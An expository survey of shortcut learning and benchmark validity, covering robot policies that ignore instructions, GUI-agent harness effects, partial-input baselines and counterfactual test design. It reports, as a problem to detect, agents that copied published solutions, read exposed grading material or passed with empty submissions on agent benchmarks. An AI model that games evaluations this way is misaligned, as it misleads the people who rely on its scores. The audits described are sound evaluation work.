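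Going by the rating can also be reasonable when inspecting the details carries a large enough penalty. The 2026 Tool-Lab study concerns agents that face such a tradeoff. Suppose the rating identifies the better product 80% of the time, reading both descriptions identifies it every time, and a correct choice is worth 1 point. Reading then gains 0.2 points on average before the penalty, so an agent should read if the penalty is 0.1 points and go by the rating if it is 0.3. A tester can vary the penalty to check whether an agent weighs it against the benefit of reading. An agent that goes by the rating in both cases does not.

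A simpler test is to give the user a requirement that only the lower-rated product meets, such as a waterproof case. Choosing the higher-rated product would then be a mistake, like the one agents made when praise led them to choose an email tool that couldn't reach enough people.

### The same desktop tasks through another interface

An agent that operates a desktop depends on a harness, the software that sends it screenshots, lists the actions it can take and turns its replies into clicks and keystrokes. *Harness Tax for GUI Agents* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.8 Flash Next on the same 55 desktop tasks through two action interfaces. Its mean score was 81.64 out of 100 with one interface and 28.90 with the other.

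The first interface has a single tool for all actions and describes positions on a grid from 0 to 999 in each direction. The second has separate tools for clicking, dragging and other actions, and takes the horizontal and vertical positions as two separate numbers, in screen pixels. The screenshots and all other settings stayed the same. In one task, the model had to insert a sound file into a presentation, and it succeeded with the first interface. With the second, it wrote `x=[780], y=[126]`, where the brackets turn each number into a list. The harness rejected this three times without explaining why, and the run ended with a score of zero before the model had clicked anything.

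This hasn't been shown to be a shortcut, because no one has identified a misleading cue on the screen. The prompt described the new format, but the model wrote something closer to the old one, which uses brackets. A habit from training could explain that. Another model, Kimi K3, scored 87.66 with the second interface and only 32.72 with the first, so the second isn't simply harder.

Formatting errors account for part of the drop. They ended 20 of the 55 runs with the second interface, compared with two with the first. Even if the model would otherwise have earned full marks on all 20 tasks, these errors would explain only 36.4 of the 52.7 lost points. The rest must come from runs in which the model's replies were valid. The model used up its 50 decisions in 16 runs with the second interface, compared with two with the first.

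One possible cause, closer to a shortcut, is that the model keeps using the 0–999 grid. On a screen 1,920 pixels wide and 1,080 high, it would then write (500, 500) for the center and click 460 pixels too far to the left. Misses that followed this pattern would mean the model was applying a rule that had worked in training and ignoring the instructions that made the rule wrong. Scattered misses would suggest unfamiliarity. Zhao and colleagues compared whole interfaces that differ in several ways, so their scores can't distinguish between these causes. Changing one element at a time, as experimenters do with paired clean and noisy interfaces, would help.

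Unfamiliarity is the better explanation for the formatting errors, because Qwen corrected them easily. When its first reply to a decision was invalid and the harness returned an error message, Qwen produced a valid reply within three attempts 98.7% of the time. But 38% of the runs that included such a correction still scored zero.

Training on several harnesses also helped a little. After fine-tuning on data of which 10% came from a mix of harnesses, a smaller model, Qwen3.8 27B, improved from 49.8 to 57.0 on the second interface and from 75.1 to 80.3 on the first, so the gap between them narrowed only from 25.3 to 23.3 points. Current models vary widely in their sensitivity to the harness. Across 126 combinations of interface, reply format and history, the middle 80% of mean scores ranged from 84 to 94 for GPT-6 Astra and from 33 to 91 for Kimi K3.

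### Why ignoring the instruction costs so little

A vision-language-action model is a robot policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text, then train it on demonstrations in which a person guides the robot through a task. If every picture of a closed drawer comes with the instruction "open the drawer", the policy can select the right movements from the picture alone.

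Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, derive a limit on how much such a policy loses in training by ignoring the instruction. Write $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action. Entropy, $H$, measures uncertainty, so $H(a \mid v)$ is the average uncertainty about the demonstrated action for someone who sees the image. If the loss is the negative log-probability of the demonstrated action, the lowest average loss a policy can reach equals this uncertainty:

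$$L_{\text{image}} = H(a \mid v), \qquad L_{\text{both}} = H(a \mid v, \ell).$$

The joint uncertainty about action and instruction can be added up in either order:

$$H(a \mid v) + H(\ell \mid v, a) = H(\ell \mid v) + H(a \mid v, \ell).$$

Rearranging gives the cost of ignoring the instruction:

$$L_{\text{image}} - L_{\text{both}} = H(\ell \mid v) - H(\ell \mid v, a) \leq H(\ell \mid v).$$

The last step holds because uncertainty about a written instruction can't be negative. So the loss is at most the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image.

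If 99% of the pictures of a certain drawer come with "open the drawer" and 1% with another instruction, the picture leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the instruction. A model that ignores the instruction therefore loses at most that much information. The limit rises to 1 bit if the two instructions are equally common, and to 3.3 bits if there are ten equally common instructions.

A policy may still use the instruction even when ignoring it would raise the loss only slightly. If the image and the instruction both identify the task, the policy can use either one, just as an agent could use the [REF] tag or the need for a search. Xu and colleagues argue that training favors the image because the part of the model that produces movements starts from random weights and an image-only rule is simpler. Many of these models also train on squared error instead of log-probability, so the bound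 is only a guide to their actual losses.

The same argument works in the other direction. If an object always stands in the same place during training, the instruction "pick up the butter" nearly determines where the butter is. Let $x$ be the object's location, one of a finite number of places. Ignoring the location shown in the image then increases the loss by at most $H(x \mid \ell)$, which is close to zero. A policy could therefore learn to go to a remembered place for each instruction without looking for the object.

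### Policies trained without instructions

In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested the first possibility with a withheld-input baseline, a policy trained on images alone, without instructions. The table compares its success rates with those of the same type of policy trained on both images and instructions. RoboCasa and LIBERO are sets of simulated household tasks.

| Test | Image and instruction | Image only |
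|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 47.8% | 44.6% |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| LIBERO Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In most of these tests, each scene is paired with one task, so the image is nearly enough to identify the task. In LIBERO Goal, the same scene can be paired with different tasks, such as putting a bowl in a drawer or on a stove. The suite has ten tasks, and a policy that always performed the same one would succeed about 10% of the time, which is close to the image-only result.

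The small gap on RoboCasa shows that a policy could score almost as well there without instructions. Lian and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary policies ignore their instructions, but a tester would have to change an ordinary policy's inputs to learn what it relies on. In LIBERO Goal, the policy trained on both inputs must have used the instructions to reach 97.4%. Results on RoboCasa also varied widely by task, despite the small average gap. Without instructions, success rose from 46% to 70% at moving a bottle into a cabinet and fell from 60% to 26% at moving an object from a plate to a bowl.

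### The scene's usual task or the object's old place

In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six policies on five LIBERO tasks. In one test, they swapped the requested object with another and kept the instruction the same. In the other, they kept the scene the same and requested a different object in it. They recorded where the gripper first closed, which shows where the arm went even if it later dropped the object.

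The first test can't distinguish the two shortcuts, because the requested object's old place is also where the arm usually goes in that scene. The second separates them:

| What the policy follows | Object moved, same instruction | Same scene, new object requested |
|---|---|---|
| The scene | Object's old place | Place for the scene's original task |
| A place remembered for the instruction | Object's old place | Place where the new object stood in its own training scenes |
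| The object in the image | Object's new place | Where the new object is now |

When the object moved, five of the policies almost always went to its old place. The sixth, $\pi_{0.5}$, reached the moved object in 42 of 200 runs. In the second test, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA performed the scene's original task, so the instruction hardly affected where they went. $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, and usually $\pi_{0.5}$, went to where the newly requested object had stood in training, using the instruction as a label for that place.

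Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues studied the scene shortcut with a more controlled cue in *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026). They trained each policy on two tasks and filmed each task from a different camera angle. In the test, they swapped the angles, so the view matched one task and the instruction named the other. With the largest difference in angle, $\pi_0$ attempted the task that matched the view in 99% of these runs and $\pi_{0.5}$ in all of them. SmolVLA never did, though it had the same training data.

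SmolVLA completed the requested task in only 10% of runs with swapped camera angles, compared with 62% with the usual angles. It wasn't following the view, so the swap must have caused some other problem. A tester who looked only at success rates would have attributed its failures and those of $\pi_0$ to the same cause.

### What the policies do internally

Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the policies could still find an object by name. They measured attention from the object's name to each part of the image. Attention weights determine how strongly one part of a model's input influences the processing of another. After they moved a wine bottle, the share of $\pi_{0.5}$'s attention on the bottle's new location rose from 0% to 30%. In $\pi_0$ and $\pi_0$-FAST, attention didn't shift to the new location.

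$\pi_{0.5}$ therefore had information about the new location but usually went to the old one. An instruction can affect its movements directly or by changing how the model processes the image, which then guides the arm. The researchers blocked each path in turn while the object was in a new place. Under a stricter count, which excluded cases where the new place was also a familiar destination from another task, the unmodified policy reached the object in 29 of 200 runs.

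| Path blocked | Reaches to the moved object |
|---|---|
| Neither | 29 of 200 |
| Instruction through the image | 0 of 200 |
| Instruction directly to movement | 64 of 200 |

The increase to 64 is good evidence that the direct path pulls the arm toward the old place. With that path blocked, the policy still reached the object in 199 of 200 runs when nothing had moved, which suggests that the block did not simply damage the policy. The fall to zero is weaker evidence, because earlier research found that disturbing the exchange between image and text can also cause serious failures in the original scenes.

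Gerigk and colleagues found a similar competition in the camera-angle experiment. They compared a policy's internal state $h$ in a swapped run with its average state in the two training combinations, one with the same task ($c_{\text{task}}$) and one with the same view ($c_{\text{cue}}$):

$$m = \frac{\lVert h - c_{\text{task}}\rVert - \lVert h - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}{\lVert c_{\text{task}} - c_{\text{cue}}\rVert}$$

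A positive value means the state is closer to the one that goes with the view. Across 21 combinations of model and camera angle, this number closely tracked how often the policy followed the view. Computing it requires only the first image of a run and no robot movement. Blocking attention layer by layer showed that the image pushed the state toward the wrong task in the early layers of all three models examined. In later layers, the instruction largely corrected this in SmolVLA but only weakly in $\pi_0$.

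### Changing the data

The proposed repairs act at different points, and the most direct is to change the demonstrations. *Perturbot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes three shortcuts that successful demonstrations encourage. A policy may reach for whatever is prominent in the robot's wrist camera, because that was always the target in training. It may pick up a bowl when asked to push it, because the word "bowl" always came with picking up. It may also lift after its gripper has closed on nothing, because closing was always followed by a lift in training.

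Perturbot changes the data in three ways:

- It edits distracting objects into the wrist camera's images, away from the gripper's path, so the recorded movement remains correct.
- It adds detailed captions that name the action, the object and its position.
- It adds pieces of failed attempts and random movements, with captions that describe what the robot did in them.

The researchers tested this on $\pi_{0.5}$ with a real robot that had to put named objects in named containers. The first column shows success in 50 such cases, and the others show failures in separate 50-trial tests.

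| Training | Success | Reached for a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
| Twice as many demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| Wrist camera removed | 26% | 12% | 88% |
| Perturbot | 84% | 20% | 24% |

Doubling the number of demonstrations barely affected the shortcuts because the added demonstrations contained the same associations. Removing the wrist camera nearly eliminated reaches for distractors, but the policy then selected the requested object only 48% of the time, compared with 90% for Perturbot.

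To detect this kind of false improvement, Liu and colleagues score a policy on two kinds of edit to its input. Some edits should leave its movement unchanged, such as a distractor outside its path, and $R$ is how much it moves differently anyway. Others should change the movement in a known way, such as naming another object, and $S$ is the fraction of the required change that it makes. The combined score is

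$$\text{GroundFscore} = \frac{2S(1-R)}{S + (1-R)}.$$

A policy that ignores its input has $R = 0$ and $S = 0$ and scores zero. A policy that reacts strongly to everything, with $R = S = 0.9$, scores 0.18. Across 36 trained policies, the score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well the policies avoided failures in the shortcut tests, while ordinary task success had a correlation of 0.31.

The gains are large, but the results need replication. With ordinary demonstrations, success rose from 30% to 48%, by exactly 6 points each time the researchers doubled the data. That is surprisingly regular, given that a single set of 50 cases has a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. Relabeling also can't teach the policy an action that no demonstration shows, such as reopening the gripper after an empty grasp and trying again.

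### Changing the training objective

LangForce leaves the demonstrations alone and rewards a policy for actions that depend on the instruction. It estimates how likely an action is given only the image, $P_{\text{image}}(a)$, and given both inputs, $P_{\text{both}}(a)$, and aims to increase

$$\log P_{\text{both}}(a) - \log P_{\text{image}}(a).$$

By Bayes' rule, this difference equals how much knowing the action raises the log-probability of the instruction, given the image. It is high when the action reveals something about the instruction that the image doesn't. Average success rose from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks that look different from the training data, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa.

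It's less clear that the formula explains these gains. In the implementation, the information about the action comes from a branch of the model that receives only the image, so it can't reveal anything about the instruction that the image doesn't already contain. Lian and colleagues also report that the repaired model is worse at predicting instructions from images, at 9.47 nats per token compared with 8.51, and interpret this as healthy uncertainty about the task. But ten equally likely instructions involve only 2.3 nats of uncertainty in total. Both figures are so high that they probably reflect a general loss of skill at predicting text.

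Task scrubbing, the repair by Gerigk and colleagues, makes it harder for the model to infer the task from the image. During training, a small classifier learns to identify the task from the processed image, while the part of the model that processes images learns to make the classifier less accurate. The table shows average results on the camera-angle test before and after the repair.

| Policy | Success with swapped angles | Followed the view | Success with usual angles |
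|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10% → 73% | 0% → 0% | 62% → 74% |
| $\pi_0$ | 0% → 48% | 99% → 0% | 70% → 69% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0% → 28% | 100% → 28% | 66% → 45% |

For $\pi_{0.5}$, the repair worked in two of three training runs. The policy from the third still followed the view about 90% of the time. On a real robot, task scrubbing raised one policy's success rate from 0% to 100% when a cup's color and a towel in the background suggested the wrong side, though the researchers trained only one policy per condition.

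The cue remains in the model after the repair, since new classifiers could still identify the task from the processed image. Gerigk and colleagues think the repair works because the visual signal kept changing during training, which made the instruction the steadier guide. They chose the strength of the repair for each model partly by its success on swapped cases, so a developer would need some conflict cases to tune the method and could consider adding them to the training data instead.

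### Changing how the policy acts

Pathway-Separated Guidance, the repair by Zhang and colleagues, requires no training. $\pi_{0.5}$ produces a movement by starting from random noise and correcting it in small steps. At each step, the method computes the correction $u$ as usual, then again with each path from the instruction blocked. The differences measure what each path contributes:

$$u_{\text{image}} = u - u_{\text{image path blocked}}, \qquad u_{\text{direct}} = u - u_{\text{direct path blocked}}.$$

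It then strengthens the first contribution and subtracts the second:

$$\tilde{u} = u + \alpha\,u_{\text{image}} - u_{\text{direct}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how much to strengthen the path through the image. In LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with moved objects and changed requests, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached moved objects 52.6% of the time with the method and 22.0% without it. Its task success was 40.8% with the method, compared with 16.6% before. The shortcut is still in the weights and would return if the developer switched the method off. The method also depends on the policy being able to find the object, so it would probably do little for $\pi_0$, which never reached a moved object when either path was blocked.

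| Repair | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbot | Training images, captions and examples | Actions that nobody recorded |
| LangForce | Reward for actions that depend on the instruction | The same demonstrations |
| Task scrubbing | How the model processes images during training | The cue, still readable inside the model |
| Pathway-Separated Guidance | Each step of producing a movement | All the weights, including the shortcut |

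A repair for one shortcut may not help with the other. LangForce strengthens the influence of the instruction, which should help a policy that follows the scene instead of the instruction. But if a policy remembers a place for each instruction, the instruction itself sends the arm to the wrong place when the object moves. Xu and colleagues tested LangForce on LIBERO-PRO and found an average success rate of 21% when the request changed and 7% when the object moved.

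Their own method, APT, first trains the movement part of the model on images alone, then adds instructions. Its best version averaged about 27% on both kinds of change. On the tasks with moved objects, Pathway-Separated Guidance reached 40.8%, APT's best version 24% and LangForce 10%. A rough comparison is reasonable because the two research groups measured almost the same success rate for unmodified $\pi_{0.5}$ on these tasks (17% and 16.6%), although LangForce and APT use different underlying models.

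Task scrubbing could have the same weakness as LangForce, since it also makes a policy rely more on the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues changed which view or background went with each instruction, but they didn't test whether the policy could find a requested object in a new place, so a policy that remembered one place for each instruction might pass their test.

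## Checking whether a test can be passed without the skill

Before using a test to look for shortcuts in an agent, a tester should check whether the test can be passed without the skill it is meant to measure. The simplest check is to remove the information the task should require and see how well a system still scores. A system run this way is a withheld-input baseline. On RoboCasa, for example, robot policies did almost as well without instructions as with them.

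For the [REF] data, a developer could train a small classifier to decide from only the first word of each task whether to search. It would be right on about 95% of new tasks. The developer could run this check before training any agent, and without already suspecting the tag.

### Sentence pairs with one sentence missing

This kind of check became well known in 2018 through research on natural language inference, the task that Joshi and colleagues used. Each example has two sentences, a premise followed by a hypothesis. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, these did clearly better than always giving the most common answer. On SNLI, which has more than half a million pairs, the classifier scored 69.0%, compared with 34.3% for the most common answer. On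 another dataset, it scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which read both sentences, had scored 80.6%.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, reached 67.0% on SNLI with a classifier that used only single words and word pairs. They traced the clues to how the dataset was made. Paid workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence that was definitely true, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. For the false sentence, many used a word like "nobody" or mentioned a cat, since many captions described dogs. For the sentence that might be true, they often added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick", a phrase from the example in their instructions.

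The researchers then divided the test items into those their classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. The researchers took the gap as evidence that the full models relied heavily on the same clues, but the second group may also contain harder items.

Deleting the easy items can create new clues. If a developer removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then signals that the answer is entailment or neutral. Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing such words across the answers instead.

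### Multiple-choice tests without the question

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to choose the correct option without seeing the question.

| Test | Chance | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 87% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
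| MMMU-Pro, without the image | 10% | 51% |

Some of these tests were attempts to fix earlier ones. Models could often solve the original TruthfulQA by choosing the odd one out, so its developers released a version with only one wrong option per question. GoldenSwag is a corrected part of HellaSwag, but its options give away the answer even more often. MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra wrong options. The options-only score is slightly higher than on MMLU, even though the extra options should have made guessing harder.

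The result also depends on how hard the tester tries. Qwen3-4B scored 41% on MMLU-Pro when Chandak and colleagues trained it on the answer options, but 23% when they only prompted it.

A model may also do well without the question because it can work out what the question was. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) found that in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, a model shown only the answer options scored higher than it would have by always picking the most common answer. It also found that models could sometimes reconstruct the question. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) studied this in 12 newer models. GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a test of grade-school science, from the options alone.

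The researchers read 180 of the models' explanations for their ARC answers. Some used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number, but more often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or guessed the question. Guessed questions matched the meaning of the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered wrongly. The explanations may not fully reflect how the models chose, but they suggest that part of the options-only score comes from knowledge the test is meant to measure.

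*BenchMarker* (2026) therefore uses a stricter rule. It flags a question only if models can answer it from the options alone and if the question they infer from those options differs from the real one.

### Agents that do nothing or follow a script

A tester can withhold an agent's instruction, its observations or even its ability to act. The easiest of these baselines to run is an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested one on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. In 38% of the airline tasks, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if the database stays the same. An agent that returned an empty response therefore scored 38%, while a GPT-4o agent scored 35%.

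Refusing is correct in these tasks, but the score doesn't distinguish an agent that checked the ticket rules from one that did nothing. An overall score of 35% could mean that an agent completed none of the tasks that require action, or as many as 56% of them (35 out of 62). Reporting the two kinds of task separately would remove this ambiguity, and requiring a correct explanation for each refusal would stop an empty response from passing.

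The retail half of τ-bench has the same problem on a smaller scale. Zhu and colleagues put the share of impossible tasks at 6%, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that an agent that did nothing passed 5 of the 115 tasks.

*CogArena* (2026) gives agents psychology experiments and compares their scores with those of a script that presses random keys. The script's average overall score was 31.3, partly because it got full marks for reaching the end of every experiment. Without this baseline, a reader might think a score of 35 showed some ability. After an earlier run of the script, the researchers tightened, replaced or dropped four checks that random responses had passed too easily.

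A simple script can show how little an agent needs to observe to complete a task. *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents* (2026) describes a household task where an agent must clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. A script chose which cabinets to visit using counts of where bowls had been in the training games. At each one, it checked only whether a bowl was there, and it finished the task in ten steps. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that an agent understands what it observes. The researchers also test trained agents directly, for example by hiding observations, giving a false hint about an object's location, or making actions fail without telling the agent.

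Developers can use the same idea while writing a test. For *No More, No Less* (2026), researchers wanted tasks that an agent could solve only by finding a clue in its computer environment. They made each instruction vaguer until Claude Opus 4.7 could no longer complete the task from the instruction alone, then put the missing information somewhere the agent would come across it. They excluded six tasks that could still be solved without the clue.

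It is useful to grade a perfect submission as well as an empty one. *BIABench* (2026), a test of image analysis in biology, runs both through the same grader. The empty submission scored zero for its results on every task. The correct answers scored about 1 on every task with an answer file, so low scores on those tasks aren't caused by a grader that rejects correct work.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

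Zhu and colleagues included checks like these in the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which they based on 17 widely used benchmarks and earlier reports of problems. Its first part, task validity, requires that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the skill being tested. The second, outcome validity, requires that the grader gives a passing score if and only if the agent completed the task. The third covers reporting, including comparisons with suitable baselines.

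Under the checklist, developers should write a program that solves each task, if possible, to show that a solution exists. They should also look for odd patterns in early results. For example, an agent that succeeds only on the hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

When the researchers applied the checklist to ten benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. Some graders accepted work after incomplete checks, and some environments left the grading material accessible to the agent. Some errors lowered scores. In OSWorld, a test of computer use, 13 of 46 browser tasks had broken because real websites had changed, which lowered one agent's score in that part of the test by 28 percentage points.

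### Protocol validity

An agent can also pass by finding the answer somewhere the developers didn't expect. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) call a test's protocol valid if success still requires the intended skill, given everything the agent can read, change or receive as feedback. In their audit, they look for evidence that the test exposed a shortcut, that the agent used it and that the grader gave credit for the result. They don't count a run if the agent opens a hidden file but doesn't use it in its answer. They count credit for an empty or invalid submission even if the agent had no strategy.

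The audit used GPT-5.5 to judge 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and flagged 431. Of these, 331 were among the 494 runs from Frontier Science, where agents usually found the paper behind a research problem and copied its solution. The audit also flagged 24 of the 36 AutoLab runs and 76 of the remaining 1,855. For several of the remaining benchmarks, it included only runs that had already looked suspicious, so their rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole.

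The 67% rate for Frontier Science is also a share of successful runs. The agents passed 494 of 960 attempts, so the flagged runs were about a third of all attempts. The true number may be higher, because the judge missed 9 of the 38 copied solutions in a hand-labeled sample. It also wrongly flagged 2 of the 12 genuine ones.

To measure how much a shortcut raises a score, Shao and colleagues subtract the score without it from the score with it:

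$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

In a subset of the Frontier Science runs, those that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the others averaged 0.403. This comparison is weaker evidence than rerunning the same agent with the paper blocked, because the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### New items from the same generator

A high score can also come from memorized answers. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger tested for this by keeping each question but replacing all four options with the correct answer, then asking the model which letter was originally correct. A model could do well only if it had seen the item before, and none of the models did much better than they would have by always choosing the most common letter.

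Testers can also write new items or change the names in old ones. A program can produce many such items, but they may share patterns that give away the answer. Shao and colleagues describe a case in which an agent had to work out which variables caused which others. The program that generated the data always listed causes before their effects. A method that used this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without it.

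Language models also leave clues to the answer in the test items they write. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that when language models wrote the hypotheses, classifiers could often identify the answer from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on other models' hypotheses than on those written by people, so using a different model to write the test may not remove the clues.

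### Causal questions with the numbers removed

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* examines CLADDER, a program that generates yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. CLADDER chooses a causal graph, a type of question and a set of probabilities, calculates the answer and fills in sentence templates. The researchers used it to generate 9,866 new questions. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 94.7% on these and 94.1% to 95.2% on the four published sets, so it probably wasn't recalling published answers. CLADDER's developers had also replaced the nouns with nonsense words, which barely changed performance.

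The templates still contain shortcuts. Many questions give the chance of an outcome without a treatment, then with it, and ask whether the treatment makes the outcome more likely. Comparing the first two numbers and checking whether the question contains "increase" or "decrease" is enough to answer nearly all of them. The researchers trained a random forest, a simple classifier made of many decision trees, on surface features like these. The table compares it with two language models that reasoned before answering.

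| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias | 100.0% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| All ten types | 86.8% | 94.7% | 93.5% |

The researchers conclude that the language models most likely learned CLADDER's patterns from public copies of its data. Their fine-tuning experiment shows that models can learn the patterns this way. Four small open models scored 52% to 64% before training on 16,000 examples, and all scored above 94% afterward.

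The results by question type weaken this explanation. On deterministic counterfactuals, the random forest did no better than chance, so its surface features can't explain the language models' high scores. The answer to every collider question depends only on whether the question asks if one thing affects another or does *not* affect it. GPT-5.6 Sol would have scored 100% by using that wording alone, but it scored 69.7%.

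The researchers also removed the background and the causal graph from the questions, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. But some questions don't need a graph. For example, 1,200 of them ask about an overall probability that can be calculated from the numbers given.

Removing the first probability, the second or all of them lowered accuracy more, but it stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. The researchers expected it to fall to 50%. That is too strict when one number remains. Suppose a question asks which of two probabilities is higher, and each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If the visible one is $p$, the best guess is right with probability $\max(p, 1-p)$, and the average is

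$$\int_0^1 \max(p,\,1-p)\,dp = 0.75.$$

A model that reasoned well could score far above chance on CLADDER questions with one number missing. Above-chance accuracy with no numbers at all is better evidence of a shortcut, because a model can often predict the direction of the effect from the question's subject alone.

Finally, the researchers tried CounterBench, a similar test from another group. Every commercial model scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, while the random forest trained on CLADDER scored 79.1%. This suggests that the models' success on CLADDER doesn't carry over to CounterBench, and that they weren't using the same features as the random forest. Surprisingly, GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning did no better than GPT-3.5. The answer key may be based on a different interpretation of the questions from the one the models used.

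The researchers recommend keeping a generator and its data private, or at least comparing language models with a simple classifier trained on the public data. The comparison takes little effort and would have revealed CLADDER's patterns early.

### From the test to the agent

A high baseline score shows that a shortcut is available, but an agent with the full input may not use it. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested this in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* with 600 edited sentence pairs. They mostly started with pairs that a classifier could label from one sentence alone, then changed the other sentence so that the correct answer was different. For example, they moved a girl and her ox from a green field to the Sahara, so the unchanged sentence, which said she was riding in a desert, became true. A model that relied only on the unchanged sentence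 would have kept its old answer. The model given both sentences was right on at least 75% of the edited pairs in every category except one, where it scored 42%.

In *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, Balepur and Rudinger (2024) built a set of 820 multiple-choice questions to detect whether language models rely on the answer options alone. They found no sign of this in 12 models that could also read the question.

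A low baseline score rules out only the shortcuts that the tester tried. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) demonstrated this in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* by adding a code word to each sentence in a pair. The two words together always revealed the answer, but neither did alone. A classifier that saw only one sentence could do no better than chance, while one that saw both could get every answer right without understanding either sentence.

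SNLI has a weaker version of this problem. Adding the last noun of the premise to the input of a classifier that otherwise saw only the hypothesis raised its accuracy from 70.1% to 74.6%. The extra word let it solve 15% of the items that had seemed to require the whole premise.

The same could happen with the [REF] tag. Suppose half the tasks come from a website that tags tasks that need a search, and the other half from a website that tags tasks that don't. If half the tasks on each site need a search, a classifier that uses only the tag or only the website will score 50%. An agent that uses both can score 100% without considering whether it needs to search.

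## Building counterfactual pairs

A withheld-input baseline shows how well a system can do with part of the information. To find out what an agent relies on when it has all the information, a tester can change one feature of a task and see whether the agent acts differently. The original and changed versions form a counterfactual pair, like the tagged and untagged versions of the math questions in the tool-use experiment.

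### The procedure

Suppose a shop uses an agent to handle refund requests. The shop refunds orders up to 30 days after delivery and refuses later requests. In the agent's training data, customers who were entitled to a refund often put the word "urgent" in the subject line, and the others seldom did. A tester who suspects that the agent responds to the word could proceed as follows:

1. Name the suspected cue and the task-relevant feature. The cue is the word "urgent", and the task-relevant feature is the number of days since delivery.
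2. Write a base case that the agent can handle. For example, a customer asks for a refund on a kettle, and the order record shows delivery 12 days ago. If the agent can't read order records at all, its mistakes reveal nothing about the cue.
3. Edit one feature. Adding "urgent" to the subject line changes the cue, and moving the delivery date back to 45 days ago changes the task-relevant feature.
4. Check that nothing else has changed, and write down the right action for each version before running the agent. If the customer's message mentions that the kettle came last week, a delivery date 45 days ago contradicts it, and the agent might reasonably ask a question instead of deciding.
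5. Run every version several times with the same settings, restoring the shop's database before each run. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so single runs can differ by chance.
6. Compare what the agent did, using the log of its tool calls. An agent can write a polite refusal after it has already issued the refund.

### Two edits and four versions

Adding "urgent" to a refund request should not change the agent's action, but changing the delivery date from 12 to 45 days ago should make the agent refuse the refund instead of granting it. Applying these edits separately and together gives four versions of the request, including the original.

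| Agent's rule | 12 days, no "urgent" | 12 days, "urgent" | 45 days, no "urgent" | 45 days, "urgent" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shop's policy | Refund | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |
| Always refund | Refund | Refund | Refund | Refund |
| Refund if "urgent" | Refuse | Refund | Refuse | Refund |
| Refund if recent and "urgent" | Refuse | Refund | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund if recent or "urgent" | Refund | Refund | Refuse | Refund |
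| Refund only late requests | Refuse | Refuse | Refund | Refund |

An agent that always refunds passes the cue edit, because adding "urgent" never changes what it does. Only the change of date exposes it.

Leaving out even one version of the request can hide a shortcut. An agent that requires both a recent delivery and the word "urgent" fails only on the recent request without the word, while an agent that accepts either one fails only on the late request marked "urgent".

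The tester also has to check whether each action is correct, not just whether it changes. An agent that refunds only late requests ignores the word and responds to the date, as it should, but it makes the wrong decision every time.

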